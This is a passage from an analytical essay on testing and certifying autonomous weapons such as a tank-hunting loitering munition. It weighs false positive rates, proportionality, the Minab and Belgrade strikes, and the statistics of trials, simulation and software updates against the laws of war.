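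Supporters of the munition can reply that more attacks also destroy more tanks. If the army was going to destroy those tanks anyway, counting wrongful strikes per tank destroyed makes sense. At the medium cut-off, the army hits two civilian vehicles for every five tanks on the first day. The next day, when only five tanks remain, it hits four civilian vehicles for every tank. With cheap munitions, the army might keep searching long after a crewed aircraft would have returned to base.

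An autonomous weapon can also misidentify more people than the alternative and still do less total harm. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes a hypothetical enemy command centre with five to ten civilians inside. An autonomous drone would kill three to five of them because it would mistake mops for rifles and telephone receivers for pistols, while a bomb would kill them all. The bomb has no false positives if the building is a command centre, so a test that counted only misidentifications would favour the weapon that kills more civilians. False positive rates are most useful for comparing weapons that would otherwise do the same damage.

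Measuring total harm also requires a reliable count of the dead. The journalists Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal investigated more than 100 coalition airstrikes in northern Iraq and found that one in five had killed civilians. That was more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged, according to Just Security.

A certificate could limit expected total harm directly. Multiplying the false positive rate by the number of civilian vehicles the munitions will examine gives the expected number of wrongful strikes. To keep that number below one per mission, munitions with a false positive rate of 2% would have to examine fewer than 50 civilian vehicles, while those with a rate of 0.05% could examine nearly 2,000. The army would have to choose an area and a duration that kept traffic below the limit. A performance standard that limited total harm would therefore lead to some of the restrictions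 that supporters of human control want.

Human operators need such a limit as well. If software like Project Maven's gives them five times as many suggestions and they approve the same share, their error rate per approval must fall to a fifth of what it was to keep the number of wrongful approvals from rising.

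## What identification accuracy leaves out

Identifying the target correctly is only one step in a lawful attack, and the law imposes duties at the other steps too.

### The steps of an attack

For the loitering munition over the farming district, somebody or something has to make these judgements:

| Judgement | Example | Does an identification score measure it? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Whether a kind of target is worth attacking | Destroying tanks here may no longer help the army | No |
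| What an object is | Tank or tractor | Yes |
| Whether the people in it are protected | The crew waves a white cloth from the hatch | Partly |
| Who else the strike would hurt | A bus is 15 metres away | Partly, since software may detect the bus but not the number of passengers |
| Whether the harm is excessive | Six passengers would die for one tank | No |
| Whether another weapon or moment would do less harm | The bus will leave in two minutes | No |
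| Whether to call off the attack | The bus arrives during the dive | No, although testers can measure how quickly the munition turns away |

Whether a target is worth attacking is a legal question as well as a tactical one. Article 52(2) of Additional Protocol I limits military objectives to objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". An identification test would count a strike on a burnt-out tank as a success if the wreck still has a tank's outline, even though destroying it again achieves nothing.

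The scores come closest to measuring how well a weapon identifies objects. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* describes distinguishing military from civilian equipment in wars between regular armies as often being a "simple object recognition exercise". It treats the risk to nearby civilians as a further question.

### Surrender, wounds and civilians who fight

Soldiers can clearly signal surrender by laying down their weapons and raising their hands, or by hoisting a white flag. Aircraft do so by waggling their wings, and ships by lowering their flags. Two sources disagree about whether autonomous weapons can recognise surrender, and neither gives an error rate. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that machines can reliably recognise patterns such as raised hands, and that some autonomous platforms already have this ability. Hehir (2026), in *AI Warfare Is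 Outpacing Our Ability to Control It*, writes that autonomous weapons can't recognise surrender, because algorithms detect patterns and miss context.

Testers could settle part of this disagreement by filming actors who put down rifles and raise their hands. A tank crew's surrender is harder to recognise from above. The crew might stop, point the gun away and open the hatches, but a crew stopping for lunch might do the same. An infrared camera may show a white flag as little more than a patch of cloth at air temperature. According to the article, surrendering crews and wounded people lying around their vehicles do create additional problems, but not insurmountable ones.

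A weapon's response to surrender also needs to be scored separately. If one tank crew in 200 tries to surrender, a munition that ignores every surrender still makes the right decision about 99.5% of tanks.

That score is hard to define under the legal standard, because what attackers should recognise depends on the information they have. According to the article, how much a weapon can recognise would depend on its distance and sensors. An army could then improve its munition's record by fitting a worse camera, because the munition would be expected to detect fewer surrenders. A regulator could prevent this by counting every surrender that the human team would have recognised with its own equipment.

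Incapacity is even harder to detect, since an unconscious person can't signal anything. A wounded crew in a stationary tank looks much like a healthy crew waiting in ambush. A pilot couldn't tell them apart either, but infantry could walk up and open the hatch. A munition might therefore do as well as the aircraft it replaces but worse than soldiers on the ground.

Civilians lose their protection from attack while they take a direct part in hostilities. Pointing a rifle is fairly easy to recognise, but software will have difficulty recognising a lookout, or someone directing mortar fire by mobile phone, because bystanders also stand on hills and make phone calls. If the software treated all these people as protected until the evidence was conclusive, the army would miss some lawful targets but would rarely kill a bystander.

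The loitering munition avoids most of this problem because it attacks only armoured vehicles. Nobody has to program it to decide whether a farmer is a lookout. But limiting its targets doesn't ensure that an attack is proportionate, since a civilian bus can stop beside a correctly identified tank.

### Why proportionality is hard to measure

An engineer can test identification by driving a tractor past the munition and checking whether the software classifies it as a tank, because everyone agrees on the right answer. There is no such agreement about which attacks are proportionate.

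Expected civilian harm is easier to estimate than the military advantage. If a bus carries 20 passengers and each has a 30% chance of dying in the blast, the expected number of deaths is six. The munition's sensors may not be able to count the passengers, but engineers can measure how fragments spread, and the army can find out how full the buses usually are.

The military advantage of destroying a tank has no unit of measurement, and it can shrink within hours. A tank on its way to a repair yard looks the same as it did when it led an attack that morning, but destroying it now brings much less advantage. Even if an army could measure that advantage, the law doesn't specify how many civilian deaths would be excessive.

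Casualty counts are essential for measuring harm, but testers can't use them to determine which decisions were right, either. The law judges an attack by what the attacker could expect beforehand. An attack may be unlawful even if the passengers happen to leave the bus just before the explosion and nobody dies, while one that kills 20 people in a cellar may be lawful if no reasonable attacker could have known about the cellar.

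The law also applies the proportionality test separately to each attack. Hehir notes that a strike that kills ten civilians can be lawful, and asks whether the law has fallen behind when an army carries out 1,000 such strikes in a day. A munition could pass the test on every strike in a campaign that killed thousands of civilians.

Precautions are difficult to score because they depend on what else the army could have done. Suppose the munition hits a tank at 14:00 and kills passengers on a nearby bus that would have left at 14:02. If the tank would have stayed where it was, the army should have waited. To score that strike, testers have to work out what would have happened if the army had waited.

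Testers can measure some precautions directly. They can drive a bus into view during the munition's dive and record how often the munition turns away in time. But other precautions, such as sending a crewed drone with a smaller warhead instead, are up to the army and outside the control of software aboard the munition.

*The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) describes a programme that the US Department of Defense launched in 2022 to organise such precautions across the whole military. It called for real-time mapping of where civilians were and deeper analysis of the risks before an attack. The Trump administration ended it in 2025. Ending such a programme can make attacks much more dangerous for civilians without changing any weapon's identification score.

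### If distinction governs uses of weapons

The law may not require the weapon itself to make some of these judgements. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* argues that the law imposes duties on people, not on their equipment. Rifles are lawful even though they can't tell a soldier from a civilian. According to the article, an autonomous weapon isn't an agent either, so it doesn't carry out an attack in the legal sense. It executes a process that a commander started, and the commander must know the weapon's limitations well enough to use it lawfully.

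The article applies this even to a drone that targets civilians by mistake. In its example of the enemy command centre, the drone mistakes cleaners' mops for rifles but kills fewer civilians than a bomb would. The article counts the cleaners' deaths as incidental harm, like the deaths of people near a bomb, because the commander directed the drone at the command centre. It assumes that proportionality would permit up to 20 civilian deaths there, so either weapon would pass, but it concludes that the commander may not choose the bomb.

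This reasoning turns misidentification into a question of proportionality, which the commander has to answer before launch. The commander can answer it for the command centre, whose location and rough number of civilian workers are known. But the officer who sends a munition over the farming district doesn't know which tank it will find or who will be nearby. The article requires that users be able to reasonably assess the likely consequences, and it warns that weapons without limits on time and area could pose grave risks. Its argument is therefore much weaker for a munition that searches for hours.

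Treating the commander as the only agent also overlooks the judgment of individual soldiers. Soldiers entering the command centre would each have a duty not to shoot a cleaner, and one who noticed the mop could hold fire. The drone might still kill fewer cleaners than frightened soldiers would, but nobody could notice its mistake after launch.

### When a bus stops beside the tank

An officer launches the munition at 9:00 for a one-hour search. At 9:40 it finds a tank at a crossroads, and a bus with 20 passengers stops beside it. The software identifies both vehicles correctly. Whether the munition attacks depends on who judges proportionality, and when.

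The officer could make one judgement for the whole mission and leave only identification to the munition. Suppose the officer plans 20 such strikes, expects ten civilian deaths in total, or one for every two tanks, and considers that acceptable. All ten deaths might come from a single strike. If that strike is the one at the crossroads with the bus, the munition dives anyway, because its instructions don't mention buses. Someone watching would probably have waited. Article 57 requires an attacker to call off an attack when it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive, but here it doesn't become apparent to anyone. A single judgement before launch is reasonable for a short search of an empty road, but not for this search.

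Schmitt and Thurnher propose that people set conservative limits in advance. They point out that even a fully autonomous weapon needs someone to program its parameters and someone to decide where to use it. One limit might require the munition to hold fire if a civilian vehicle is within 50 metres of the target. It would then circle until the bus left or its hour ran out. Testers could measure how often the software failed to detect a bus within that distance, including one half hidden by trees.

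The limit is hard to choose. Three expected civilian deaths might be acceptable for a tank about to fire on a village, but not for one on its way to a repair yard, and the munition can't distinguish between the two. The limit therefore has to suit the least important tank the munition might encounter, which means setting it close to zero. The munition then attacks only when almost no civilian deaths are expected, which largely avoids the need to weigh civilian lives against military advantage.

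This protects the passengers, but enemy crews could park next to buses and houses to avoid attack, even though the law forbids using civilians as shields. The munition would also have to spare a tank that was shelling a village from a crowded street. The army would need another way to attack such tanks, with a person deciding whether the harm to civilians would be excessive.

Tests can show that the munition obeys its limit, but not that the limit suits the battle in which it is used. Suchman cites a similar distinction by David Parnas, a computer scientist who worked on missile defence in the 1980s. Parnas distinguished between whether a program executes its specifications correctly and whether it can assess if they apply in the conditions it meets. Suchman argues that military rules always rely on people to interpret them on the spot, and that nobody can write out that ability in advance.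 A limit near zero reduces the danger, because a munition that encounters something unexpected near its target is more likely to hold fire. It doesn't help when the software fails to detect the unexpected thing.

The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti argue in *The Obligation to Exercise Discretion in Warfare* that autonomous weapons are unlawful because a state must exercise discretion in each case rather than fix its decisions in advance. They draw on administrative law, which requires officials with power over people to remain open to the facts of each case. An official who rejects every late application without reading any fails in that duty, even if most deserved rejection. Lieblich and Benvenisti think an army owes similar consideration to people it might kill.

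Their argument applies even if the munition waits for the bus to leave. The passengers survive, but nobody has considered their situation or the tank crew's. The objection is to how the state makes the decision, so a better test score can't resolve it.

One objection to the argument is that armies routinely fix decisions in advance, since soldiers follow rules of engagement that someone may have written weeks earlier. A defender of the argument could answer that soldiers can hold fire when a rule plainly doesn't fit, whereas the officer using the munition decided 40 minutes before the bus arrived. The argument is therefore stronger against long searches than short ones. It also applies to operators who approve every image on their screen, since they exercise hardly any discretion either.

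A limit near zero is the best of these arrangements for someone who cares mainly about whether the passengers survive, but someone who thinks people are entitled to a human decision will still want an operator to look.

### Accurate strikes on the wrong buildings

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American bomber hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade with satellite-guided bombs and killed three Chinese journalists. George Tenet, then director of the CIA, told a congressional committee that July that the agency had meant to hit the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms procurement office. The agency's officers knew the street address but used a flawed method to locate the building. The databases that should have revealed the mistake didn't show the embassy at its current address. An intelligence officer raised doubts about the target, but the strike went ahead. China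 didn't accept that the bombing was an accident.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war with Iran, two American Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the town of Minab. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). Other counts differ, and Iranian state media reported that 168 children died.

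The school stood on land that had belonged to a Revolutionary Guard compound. Commercial satellite images showed walls separating it from the military area by about 2017, and a football field and brightly painted structures the following year. According to The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike*, which relays a Bloomberg investigation, an American analyst recorded changes to the site in 2019. But the note went into a separate system, and the main targeting database still listed the site as a Guard facility.

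The US military had later chances to notice the mistake. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school*, citing CNN, reports that the Pentagon's systems flagged some Iranian target records as outdated and that senior commanders approved some strikes anyway. Two of CNN's sources said the commanders did so for "expediency" and that doing so contributed directly to the school strike. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, and officials told the Los Angeles Times that the pressure for such a large assault had left less time to finalise targets. The Pentagon's depleted civilian-protection units never reviewed the site.

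Officials also said that some staff trusted the Maven system too much and expected it to detect outdated intelligence. Palantir, which makes the system, told Bloomberg that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software had caused the strike.

In September 2026, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of an indiscriminate attack. The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* quotes the mission's finding that the United States directed the strikes at the school building while aware of a substantial risk that it was civilian. The mission said American forces had relied on intelligence that a senior commander was there without adequately verifying it. President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose. The mission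 found recklessness, so its finding doesn't depend on anyone having known that the building was a school.

The Pentagon hadn't published its own report by mid-October. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* reported that top officials wanted to withhold it until after the elections at the earliest. The details of the American investigation therefore come from anonymous officials.

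People approved both strikes, so a human control mandate that required only approval would have allowed them. Testing the weapons' accuracy would not have prevented them either. Cummings cites the Tomahawk as a weapon that already meets her design criterion, and at Minab it hit the building planners had chosen. Under her proposal, the senior official who certified the target would have had to catch the mistake.

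The loitering munition doesn't rely on a list of addresses, so it can't make exactly this error. But someone has to write its target profile, which can also go out of date. If the enemy converted old armoured carriers into ambulances, the munition might match them perfectly to its profile and attack them.

Better recognition software might have helped at Minab by comparing the database entry with recent satellite images and flagging the football field. But commanders had reportedly disregarded other warnings, so they might have disregarded that one too. A regulator could instead set standards for the targeting organisation, such as the maximum age of the images or the share of flagged records that analysts must recheck before a strike. Officials reportedly relied on images of Minab that were about seven years old. A rule against using images more than a month old would be crude, but it would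 have stopped this strike if commanders had obeyed it.

### Scoring whole attacks

A broader test could score the decision to attack as well as the identification. Testers might prepare 300 scenarios with video, maps, orders and intelligence reports. In one, a bus stops beside the target tank. In another, the tank's crew climbs out with raised hands. In a third, a smaller weapon is available ten minutes away. Experienced commanders and military lawyers would decide whether to attack, wait, change weapons or call off the attack. They would see only the information an attacker would have at the time, because knowing the outcome would distort their judgement. The munition and ordinary targeting teams would then face the same scenarios.

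The experts wouldn't always agree. Suppose at least nine in ten give the same answer in 180 of the 300 scenarios. Testers can score those much as they score identification, and a munition that attacks where almost every expert would hold fire should fail. The other 120 have no agreed answer and probably include most of the difficult proportionality judgements. Testers could require the munition to hold fire in all 120, which would be another conservative limit.

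Testers could also check whether the munition disagrees with the panel more often than its members disagree with each other. If a typical expert sides with the majority of the others in 85% of scenarios, a munition that does so in 88% is within the normal range of expert opinion. Testers would still need to count the two kinds of disagreement separately, since attacking when most experts would wait is usually worse than waiting when most would attack.

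A test scenario also supplies facts that a real attacker would have to discover. If the file wrongly describes the Minab building as a Revolutionary Guard facility, even excellent lawyers may approve the strike, and a system that reaches the same decision will get full marks. To catch this kind of mistake, testers would have to put outdated records and contradictory notes into the files and see whether anyone asked for a new image. The munition can't ask for one, so testers would have to test the people who choose its search area and write its target profile.

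Such a test seems feasible for a munition that targets tanks on open roads and holds fire when civilians are near, because experts would probably agree about most of the scenarios. It would be much harder for attacks on people in a city, because testers would struggle to stage the behaviour that matters and experts would disagree more often. A weapon that held fire in every disputed case would rarely attack.

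## Testing a weapon against the threshold

A test score is evidence only of how a weapon performs in conditions similar to those of the test. Someone therefore has to write down which conditions the certificate will cover before testers count any errors.

### The certified context

For the loitering munition over the farming district, the certified context would have to specify at least:

- the target types, and the civilian vehicles that use the same roads
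- the terrain and season, since a tank on dry soil looks different from a tank in snow
- the weather and light, including how warm the ground is if the munition relies on infrared
- the area and duration of the search, and the lowest base rate at which the munition may attack
- the sensor, and the height and angle from which it views vehicles
- enemy behaviour, such as camouflage, decoys and where crews park
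- the software version and the engagement cut-off

Radar researchers have studied several of these variables. Synthetic aperture radar builds a picture from the echoes an aircraft collects along its flight path, and it works at night and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a survey of the field, reports that software trained in one set of conditions often does worse when the viewing angle, the target's configuration or the sensor's settings change. It suggests this may be because the software learns correlations that hold only within one collection of images, a problem that would apply to cameras too. If every tank in the training images stood on grass and every tractor on a road, for example, the software could score well by recognising grass.

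The new images in a test may differ very little from the training images. *Collaborative Learning of Scattering and Deep Features for SAR Target Recognition* (2025) describes how researchers use MSTAR, a collection of radar images of vehicles. They train software on images taken with the radar pointing 17 degrees below the horizontal. The standard test uses images taken at 15 degrees, and harder versions go up to 45 degrees. A manufacturer could honestly report a score from the standard test, but that score would be weak evidence of how well a munition would perform when approaching at 45 degrees.

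Software that has to choose among ten known types of vehicle will give any unfamiliar machine one of the ten labels, unless engineers have taught it to reject things it doesn't recognise.

Someone also has to check that battlefield conditions on the day match those the weapon was certified for. The officer who launches the munition can check the weather, the area and the software version in a minute or two. Enemy behaviour is harder to check because the enemy tries to hide it. If enemy crews started covering their tanks with farm tarpaulins last night, the officer may find out only after the munition has attacked a covered hay trailer. Conditions can also change after launch, such as when snow starts forty minutes into an hour-long search, so the munition needs some ability to detect such changes and hold fire.

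Engineers are trying to automate part of this check. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) studies how neural networks respond to images unlike those in their training. Its test images include radar pictures taken from a higher angle, where targets cast shorter shadows, and 7,200 images each of ordinary objects and random noise. Noise should be fairly easy to flag as unfamiliar. Over the farming district, the greater danger is an image that closely resembles a tank, such as an excavator with its arm lowered, because the system may not flag it.

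A human control mandate that relies on limits set before launch needs the same check. An officer who considers a one-hour search predictable has to know whether last month's trials still apply. Operators who approve each strike have an advantage, because a person who sees a tarpaulin over a gun barrel for the first time can work out what it is for. Testers would still have to find out whether operators can do this in the few seconds they have.

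Narrow contexts make both the test and the check easier. Conroy's *Spotlight Panel on Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024), prepared for a Red Cross conference, cites ships' close-in guns as an example of autonomous weapons that can be highly reliable "in a narrow range of lawful behaviours". Few objects other than missiles fly low and fast towards a warship at sea. A farming district contains far more objects that look like targets, and the mix changes with the harvest.

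### The Air Force program that was confidently wrong

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence official, described an experimental target recognition program that failed when conditions changed. According to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, a Defense One article, the program first had to find one surface-to-surface missile in data from a sensor with a slanting view. It then had to find several missiles in data from another sensor, which viewed them from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was accurate "maybe about 25 percent of the time".

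The 90% in the article's title was the program's confidence in its own answers, not a score from an earlier test. The article says the program performed well when the original conditions were perfect, but gives no figure for its accuracy in those conditions. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles changed together, so the account doesn't show which change lowered the program's accuracy. Simpson also didn't give the number of trials.

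He found the false confidence more worrying than the low accuracy, and for an autonomous weapon he is surely right. An engagement cut-off protects people only if the software's confidence roughly matches how often it is right. If a munition with a cut-off of 0.9 had been as overconfident as this program, it would have attacked, and the officer who launched it would have had no warning that about three in four of its attacks would be mistakes.

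Simpson blamed the training data. Armed forces may have a lot of overhead imagery and very little from other angles, and Chinese or Russian missiles are harder to photograph than pedestrians. The program is now about five years old, and newer software may cope much better with a change of angle. But the 2025 survey still lists poor generalisation to new conditions among the field's main challenges, so a certifier can't assume engineers have solved the problem.

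The survey also lists camouflage as a condition that alters a target's radar signature. Matviyuk, a Ukrainian weapon maker, told Air Force Times that autonomous targeting is effective for "massive offensive operations, where targets are not camouflaged". Weapon makers have little reason to volunteer their weapons' limits, so his exception for camouflaged targets is credible, but he gave no error rate.

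Attacks on decoys need a separate score. Attacking an inflatable tank in an empty field wastes a munition and harms nobody, whereas attacking the same decoy beside a farmhouse could kill a family. A test that counted every attack on a decoy as a false positive would treat these two cases as equally bad.

### How many trials a threshold needs

Suppose the threshold is a false positive rate below 1%. Testers remove the warhead and fly the munition past n civilian vehicles, and it doesn't select any of them. If the true rate is p, the probability of such a clean run is (1 − p)^n. To find the highest rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence, testers solve

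(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

The answer is close to p = 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3 and the logarithm of 1 − p is about −p when p is small. The munition must be tested on 299 vehicles without an error to show that the rate is below 1%, and on 2,995 to show that it is below 0.1%.

A limit on total harm can require even lower error rates. At a rate of 0.05%, munitions could examine nearly 2,000 civilian vehicles per mission and stay within the limit, but proving that rate would require testing them on 5,990 vehicles without an error.

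The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS called for states to conduct testing and evaluation, "including realistic simulations", but set no required level of performance or number of trials. An army could fly the munition past 50 vehicles without a mistake and claim to have complied. That result would still be compatible with an error rate of almost 6%, which would mean more than 50 wrongful strikes a day among the district's 950 civilian vehicles.

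The July 2026 draft went further by calling for variable test environments, according to the ICRC. But Singapore's delegate noted, according to a United Nations transcript, that several delegations, including the United Arab Emirates, kept asking what standard of predictability and reliability the draft required. Conroy had expected this difficulty, since how predictable a weapon must be depends on who is deciding and what they want to achieve.

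The group didn't resolve the question. According to the United Nations transcript for 3 September, the chair told delegates that it was difficult to ensure that people understood these weapons, so his revised draft required only that the weapons could be understood. The adopted report kept a requirement in that form. An army could probably meet it by providing a well-written manual, without giving an error rate.

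A test that allows no errors is short but often fails munitions that meet the standard, so a manufacturer with a good product should prefer a longer test that allows some. A munition with a true error rate of 0.5%, half the permitted level, has only a 22% chance of getting through 299 vehicles without an error. If testers use 1,950 vehicles and allow up to 12 errors, the same munition has about an 80% chance of passing, while one with a true error rate of 1% still has less than a 5% chance.

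More contexts require more tests. Four kinds of terrain, four kinds of weather, three levels of light, three viewing angles and three degrees of concealment make 432 combinations. At 299 vehicles each, a full test needs about 129,000 clean passes. Combining the conditions into one score can hide failures in one of them. A munition that makes no mistakes in nine kinds of weather but errs on 10% of civilian vehicles in the tenth averages a 1% error rate. If the army can't afford to test in snow, it is better to exclude snow from the certificate.

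Testing human operators takes just as many trials as testing a weapon. If a human control mandate required operators to approve fewer than 1% of civilian vehicles as targets by mistake, each operator would have to judge 299 civilian vehicles correctly in a row. A test that allowed some errors would need more vehicles. The army would have to repeat the test with tired operators to learn how they perform at the end of a shift.

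### Comparing the munition with people

A standard of "at least as good as human operators" requires a test of both. No finite number of trials can prove that two error rates are exactly equal, so statisticians use a non-inferiority test, which asks whether one option is worse than another by no more than a stated margin. If operators and munition both have a true error rate of p and the margin is d, the number of vehicles that each has to judge is about

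n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × 2p(1 − p) / d².

The figure 1.645 sets a 5% limit on the chance of passing a munition whose error rate is higher than the operators' by the full margin. The figure 0.842 gives a munition that performs as well as the operators an 80% chance of passing. With an error rate of 2% and a margin of half a percentage point, the munition and the operators must each judge about 9,700 civilian vehicles.

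The required number depends heavily on the munition's true error rate. In the table, the operators' error rate is always 2%, and the chances of a wrong result are the same as above.

| Claim to prove | True error rate of the munition | Vehicles for each side |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No more than half a point worse | 2% | 9,700 |
| No more than half a point worse | 1% | 810 |
| Better than the operators | 1% | 1,820 |
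| Better than the operators | 1.9% | 236,000 |

If a munition makes half as many mistakes as people, proving that it is better takes fewer trials than proving that a munition with the same error rate as people isn't much worse. Cummings's requirement that a munition be better than people could therefore take fewer trials to test than Heller's requirement that it match them, provided the munition really is much better. If it made 19 errors per thousand where people make 20, testers could hardly ever prove that it was better.

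The choice of margin is also a moral one, because a margin of half a percentage point allows up to five more wrongly selected vehicles per thousand, or nearly five more a day in the farming district. A regulator might find that unacceptable and choose a tenth of a point instead, but the test would then need about 242,000 vehicles for each side.

The army should have to show that the munition is within the margin, because small tests often miss real differences between a munition and its operators. If each were tested on 300 vehicles, for example, the operators might make 6 mistakes and the munition 12. The usual statistical test would not find this difference significant, although the munition made twice as many mistakes.

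Testers can save trials by having people and software judge the same vehicles. If half of each side's mistakes are on vehicles the other also misjudges, those mistakes cancel out, and about 5,000 vehicles are enough for the half-point margin. Testing whether the munition finds tanks takes fewer trials. If operators find 90% of tanks and the munition is allowed to find up to five percentage points fewer, about 450 tank passes for each side are enough.

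### Repeated passes over the same vehicles

All these calculations assume that the trials are independent. An army that needs 3,000 passes will probably reuse vehicles, for example by hiring 30 and flying past each of them 100 times. If the software recognises a particular tractor correctly once, it will probably do so again, so the later passes provide little new information.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of passes by

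1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of passes per vehicle and ρ, the intraclass correlation, measures how alike the results are for the same vehicle. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they are always the same. With 100 passes per vehicle and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 10.9, so 3,000 passes are worth only about 275 independent ones. A clean run would then show an error rate below about 1.1%, not 0.1%. With a correlation of 0.5, the 3,000 passes are worth about 59.

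Extra flights over the same 30 vehicles add little information. At a correlation of 0.1, no number of passes over them can provide more information than 300 independent trials. Hiring 300 vehicles and flying past each ten times also takes 3,000 passes, but provides as much information as nearly 1,600 independent trials. Changing a vehicle between passes also helps, for example by covering the tractor in mud or loading it with hay.

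Testers also can't estimate the correlation from a run without mistakes, because they have no mistakes to compare. They have to assume a value or take one from an earlier version that made more mistakes. A manufacturer who assumes that every pass is independent can claim an error rate ten times lower than the evidence supports.

The same correction applies to the human baseline. If ten operators each judge 970 vehicles, even a correlation of 0.01 among each operator's answers reduces the 9,700 judgements to the equivalent of about 900 independent ones. Testing a hundred operators on 97 vehicles each would give a much better estimate.

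### Simulation

A simulator can run a million passes overnight and add smoke, snow or a half-hidden bus at almost no cost, which makes it very useful for finding faults. If the software misidentifies simulated excavators, testers know which machines to hire for the next field trial. But a million simulated passes without an error show that the error rate is below 0.0003% only for simulated vehicles, not for real ones.

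Real images can differ from simulated ones in ways that nobody thought to model. Radar researchers can study this problem with SAMPLE, a dataset that pairs measured images of ten classes of target with careful simulations of them. *Latent space analysis* uses SAMPLE and treats getting software to work on the measured images as a separate challenge.

An army could use the same method to check its simulator. Testers would run the software on 500 real passes and on simulated copies of them. If the software made the same decisions in both versions nearly every time, testers could place some trust in simulations of slightly different conditions. But without real passes in snow, they can't know whether the simulated snow is good enough.

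Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement to the UN expert group in March 2026, warned that realistic simulations can indicate how weapons will behave only if the weapons are simpler and deterministic. The warning about complex software is reasonable, but a simulator's value depends on whether it produces the kinds of images that the munition will encounter, rather than on whether the weapon is deterministic. A neural network may always give the same answer to the same image and still give opposite answers to two images that a person couldn't tell apart.

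### Tests that can stop early

A sequential test lets testers check results as they arrive and stop once the evidence is strong enough. The simplest way to shorten a test is to stop when failure is certain. If the munition is allowed up to 12 errors in 1,950 vehicles, testers can stop at the thirteenth error. A munition with a true error rate of 5% would reach that point after about 260 vehicles on average.

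A test with suitable stopping rules can also pass a good munition early. With the same risks of a wrong decision, it would need about 1,200 vehicles on average if the true rate were 0.5%, and about 700 if it were 1%.

Testers must set the rules for stopping and passing before the test begins. Suppose an army keeps testing a munition on batches of 299 vehicles until it gets through one batch without an error. A munition with a true error rate of 1% has a 5% chance of passing any one batch, but about a 40% chance of passing at least one of ten. Even in a sequential test, where the rules for stopping early are set in advance, an army that stops early may have tested the munition on only a few types of vehicle.

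### Silent running beside human operators

In a silent trial, the army installs the munition's software on crewed drones and records what it would have attacked, while operators make all the decisions. This tests the software on real traffic and a real enemy without its mistakes harming anyone. A crew that inspects 200 civilian vehicles a day would need 25 days to reach the 5,000 required to compare its decisions with the software's on the same vehicles.

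To compare the error rates of people and software, the army only needs to find out what a vehicle really was when the two disagree. When they agree, they are either both right or both wrong, so the case doesn't affect the difference between their error rates. If each misidentifies 2% of 5,000 vehicles and half of their mistakes are on the same vehicles, investigators can concentrate on the 100 vehicles where they disagree.

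Investigators who check only the vehicles on which the software and the crew disagreed will miss about 50 that both misjudged. A silent trial with this shortcut can therefore show whether the software is worse than the crew, but not how dangerous either is. To estimate that, investigators would also have to check a random sample of the vehicles on which both agreed.

The 5,000 sightings may include only a few hundred vehicles, since the same farmers use the same roads every day, so the correction for repeated passes applies here too. The crew also chooses where to point the camera. If the drone circles at a height of five kilometres and the munition flies at 500 metres, the view may change in the way that made the Air Force program fail. Silent running is the best of the cheaper methods if the army can put the munition's own sensor on an aircraft that flies the munition's route.

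### Combat data

Records of real attacks come from the conditions that matter most, but an army can't use them to get a munition its first certificate without first flying it uncertified. The records also lack some of the data a certifier needs. Investigators can inspect what the munition hit, but unless it sends back its data, they have no record of the tanks it failed to attack or the tractors it correctly ignored.

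Suppose the army reports 200 attacks without a wrongful strike. The share of wrongful attacks is probably below 1.5% if investigators find every mistake, or below 3% if they find only half. Neither figure is a false positive rate, because nobody has counted the civilian vehicles that the munition examined.

Combat data are more useful for checking whether a certificate still holds. If tests predicted one wrongful strike in 200 attacks and the army finds six, either something has changed or the test was poor. Testers should look for the cause before the army launches more munitions.

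### When the software changes

A certificate covers only the version that testers examined. Even a small update may change how the munition treats some vehicles. For example, engineers might train it to stop attacking excavators and find that it also stops attacking tanks fitted with bulldozer blades.

The December 2025 draft asked states to review modifications with "a significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Stop Killer Robots wanted to delete "significant" because the word would invite permissive readings. The objection also has a technical basis, because engineers often can't tell how much a change matters until they test it. Sharpening the camera image slightly may have no effect, or it may change how the software handles muddy vehicles. But a full legal review of each correction to the battery display would be a waste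 of time.

A reasonable compromise is for testers to record the sensor data from the original trials and run every new version on it overnight. If the new version decides differently about 30 of 10,000 vehicles, they can examine those 30. If it corrects 20 old mistakes and makes 10 new ones, its overall score improves, but the army still shouldn't use it if all 10 new mistakes involve ambulances.

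Recordings don't show what the munition would have seen if the new software had steered it differently, and they become useless if the army fits another camera. Engineers who see the same recordings often enough will also start designing for them, whether or not they mean to. Each major software version therefore needs some new vehicles and a period of silent running.

An enemy can change its tactics faster than an army can retest a weapon. If enemy tank crews start covering their vehicles with tarpaulins on Monday, engineers may have an update by Thursday, but a new field trial takes weeks. The old version shouldn't attack among covered vehicles, because its certificate doesn't include them, and the new version has no certificate yet. In the meantime, the army would have to use other weapons or have operators approve the munition's strikes.

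A munition that kept learning in flight would have no fixed version to certify. The December 2025 draft said that a weapon must not significantly modify its own mission parameters without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. It is unclear whether "mission parameters" includes the criteria the software uses to recognize a tank. A performance standard would have to forbid changes to those criteria as well.

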